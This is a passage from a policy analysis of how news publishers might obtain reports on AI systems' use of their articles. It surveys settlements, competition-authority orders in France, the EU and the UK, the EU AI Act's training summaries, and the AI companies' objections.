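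But a payment doesn't have to come with a usage report. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by book authors, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. The sum was the same however much a book had contributed to the model, so nobody needed to measure use. The judge had already ruled that training on the books was fair use but that building a library from pirated copies was not, so the settlement dealt with the piracy. It left open whether a company may train on news or ground answers in it, and it gave Anthropic no licence for future use.

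Canada's Online News Act, which makes large platforms bargain with publishers, had a similar result. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, and the body that distributes the money divides most of it according to how many journalists each outlet employs. A ruling on grounding could well produce more licences, as Buttle expects, but a company eager to end a lawsuit might offer a flat sum, leaving publishers to bargain separately for telemetry.

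Publishers do get some usage data through the lawsuits. In the New York case, the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Records like these could help experts work out which articles the chatbot used, but the publishers' lawyers receive them years later and can't pass them to an editor or a sales team.

### Orders from competition authorities

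France has gone furthest in ordering a platform to hand over data. On 8 July 2026, its competition authority told Meta to resume negotiations with publishers in good faith and to give them, within 15 days, the data needed to work out their payment (Rijo, 2026, *Seven publisher groups ask EU, Canada to act on AI search summaries*). The authority was acting on complaints from APIG, which represents the French general news press, and a French society that collects publishers' royalties. The order is an interim measure, which takes effect before the authority finishes investigating.

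The order to Meta builds on the neighbouring right, which entitles press publishers to payment when online platforms reuse their articles. Since 2019 French law has also required platforms to give publishers information on how people use those articles, and anything else needed to assess the payment transparently. In SPUR's terms, this information is closest to presented and engaged events. For Meta, much of it probably concerns posts and links on Facebook and Instagram. One could reasonably argue that platforms must also report groundings in AI answers, because a publisher can't assess a payment for AI use without them, but the order doesn't establish that.

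France's experience with Google shows how long enforcement can take. The authority ordered Google to negotiate in 2020 and fined it €500 million in 2021 for failing to comply. In 2024 it fined Google another €250 million, partly for using publishers' content in its Bard chatbot without telling them. Google introduced AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, in France on 22 July 2026, and APIG filed a new complaint with the authority 20 days later.

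On 9 December 2025, the European Commission began investigating whether Google abuses its dominance by using publishers' pages in AI answers without paying them fairly or letting them refuse unless they give up search traffic. The Commission can fine Google and order it to change its practices, but it has no deadline, and opening a case doesn't oblige Google to give publishers any data. In October the European Publishers Council, whose complaint preceded the case, also asked the Commission to halt Meta's new crawling terms before 20 November. According to Rijo, the council objected that Meta had removed the word "train" from the terms without ruling out training or AI-generated answers.

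Another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, already contains language close to SPUR's. It requires designated "gatekeepers", including Google Search, to give business users free, continuous and real-time access to data that they and their customers generate on the service. A newspaper could use this to ask for data on its appearances and clicks in AI Overviews. It could also ask for groundings, but Google could reply that its own software, rather than the newspaper or its readers, generates that data when it chooses sources.

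The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in search in October 2025, which lets the CMA set rules for the company. In January 2026 it proposed requiring Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews without leaving ordinary search, to credit them properly, and to be more open about how it uses their work. The final rules could differ. They might require Google only to publish an explanation, or they might require separate counts of appearances and clicks in AI answers. Only the counts would resemble usage reports. Better credit would produce more cited events but wouldn't tell a publisher how many there were. The designation covers AI Overviews but not Google's Gemini assistant, so a newspaper could get data on one Google product and nothing on another that used the same story.

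### Transparency rules for every company

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The duty began in August 2025 for new models, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Commission's template, the developer names its main public datasets and describes licensed, user-supplied and synthetic data. For crawled pages, the developer names its crawlers, gives the collection period and lists the top 10% of domains by volume of content collected. Small companies can give a shorter list.

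A large newspaper could therefore find its domain on the list, but it would not learn which articles the developer took or how often a chatbot used them. A small local newspaper might not appear at all. The developer publishes one summary for everyone and has to update it only when it trains the model further.

The summary leaves out use in answers because the duty concerns how a developer makes a model. Grounding happens later, often in a product that another company has built on the model. The Commission's notes on the template exclude material that a system retrieves while running, unless the model learns from it. A news site launched after a model finished training could supply material for thousands of that model's answers and never appear in the summary. California's similar law on training data has the same limitation.

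The UK has no equivalent duty. In December 2024 the government proposed new transparency rules and a plan to let AI developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Musicians, authors and publishers objected strongly to the plan. By the time the government reported to Parliament in March 2026, it no longer preferred the opt-out plan, and it left copyright law unchanged. The national newspapers that wrote to the prime minister in October want bots to identify themselves. That would make publishers' server logs more complete but give them no information about grounding.

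### The request to the EU–Canada summit

On 26 October 2026, seven European and Canadian trade bodies for newspapers and magazines asked for disclosure of how AI systems use news after training. In a statement carried by Business Wire, *Transatlantic Coalition* (2026), they said transparency duties should extend to "downstream data usage rights" and called SPUR's standard "a practical foundation for interoperable accountability mechanisms". They wanted the leaders of the EU and Canada, who met in Montreal on 29 and 30 October, to commit to conditions that support independent media. The statement did not include a draft law or ask the leaders to make the standard compulsory.

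The publishers don't seem to have got what they wanted. Scott (2026), in *Europe and Canada Plot a Digital Alliance as US Ties Fray*, lists the summit's digital results, including a trade agreement, supercomputing and cooperation on AI governance, but none concerns publishers or AI companies' use of news. In Canada and the European Union's *Joint Statement* (2026), the leaders promise a framework for democratic resilience that would "safeguard the integrity of the information space". That passage is about elections and foreign interference, and a publisher couldn't use it to get a usage report.

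The EU and Canada had already recognised AI's risks to journalism in December 2025, when they strengthened their digital partnership, as EUbusiness' *EU strengthens Canada digital partnership* describes. A sentence in the summit declaration would have had no legal force either, but publishers could have quoted it when the EU or Canada next revised its rules.

### Which usage events each measure would reveal

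| Measure | Usage events | Who gets the data | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence in a US copyright case | Possibly all five, for a sample | The publishers' lawyers and experts | Often years later |
| Licence signed after a ruling | Whatever the publisher negotiates | The publisher | As the licence states |
| French order to Meta | Probably presented and engaged | Publishers seeking payment | Within 15 days |
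| Commission's Google case | None so far | Nobody so far | No deadline |
| Digital Markets Act | Presented and engaged; a case for grounded | Business users that ask | Continuously |
| CMA's proposals for Google | Presented and engaged, if they require separate counts | Publishers | Depends on the final rules |
| EU training summary | None | The public | When the developer releases the model |

Competition law is most useful for requiring reports of the later events, and only from the largest platforms. Google already counts appearances and clicks, so an authority can order it to separate those figures without deciding what counts as a use. Reports of grounded events are harder to obtain, although they matter most for a licence. A publisher may never be offered a contract that provides them, and few publishers can afford to sue for them.

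### The companies' objections

OpenAI's first objection is that it owes publishers nothing. On 30 October it published extracts from 20 court filings that support fair use for training, and accused The New York Times of seeking "an undeserved payday". In one filing, a technology trade association calls training among the most clearly transformative uses a court has had to assess, because developers analyse works instead of distributing them. This argument is weaker for grounding, where an answer may repeat what an article reported that morning. It also doesn't rule out a duty to disclose, since the EU requires its training summary even from companies that had every right to use the material.

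Trade secrets are a more serious concern, since usage reports could help rivals copy a company's search system. Elon Musk's company xAI sued California over its law on training data, arguing that the state was forcing it to reveal trade secrets and to speak against its will. US companies would probably challenge a law on usage reports in the same way. Legislators could reduce the risk to trade secrets by letting each publisher see only its own figures, as SPUR's June profile does, although a large publisher would still learn a lot.

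The companies can also object on privacy grounds, as OpenAI did when it resisted handing over the 20 million conversations. A compulsory report would go to publishers that users have never heard of. This objection is much weaker if the reports give daily totals than if they list each event separately.

The main practical objection to requiring the reports is their volume. If a chatbot gave 100 million answers a day and loaded three articles for each, it would have to send 300 million grounded events daily. A large company already handles those articles, so it could count them with fairly little extra work. A start-up might struggle, and so might a local newspaper that had to store the reports. The law would also have to define "publisher", because a duty owed to every website would cover far more than journalism.

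A company can also escape a duty by giving up news. Meta has blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada since 2023 to avoid paying under the Online News Act. An AI company could stop retrieving articles from a country that demanded reports. It would lose more than Meta did, because a chatbot gives worse answers without current news, but a small country that acted alone would still be taking a real risk.

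A law could meet most of these objections by requiring daily totals of groundings for each publisher, with an exemption for small developers. Publishers would find the totals hard to check, so a regulator would need the power to inspect the company's logs. That power would also extend to unlicensed use, which a private audit clause can't cover. If the law only required compliance with SPUR's June profile, a company could report just its retrievals, so legislators would have to name grounding explicitly.
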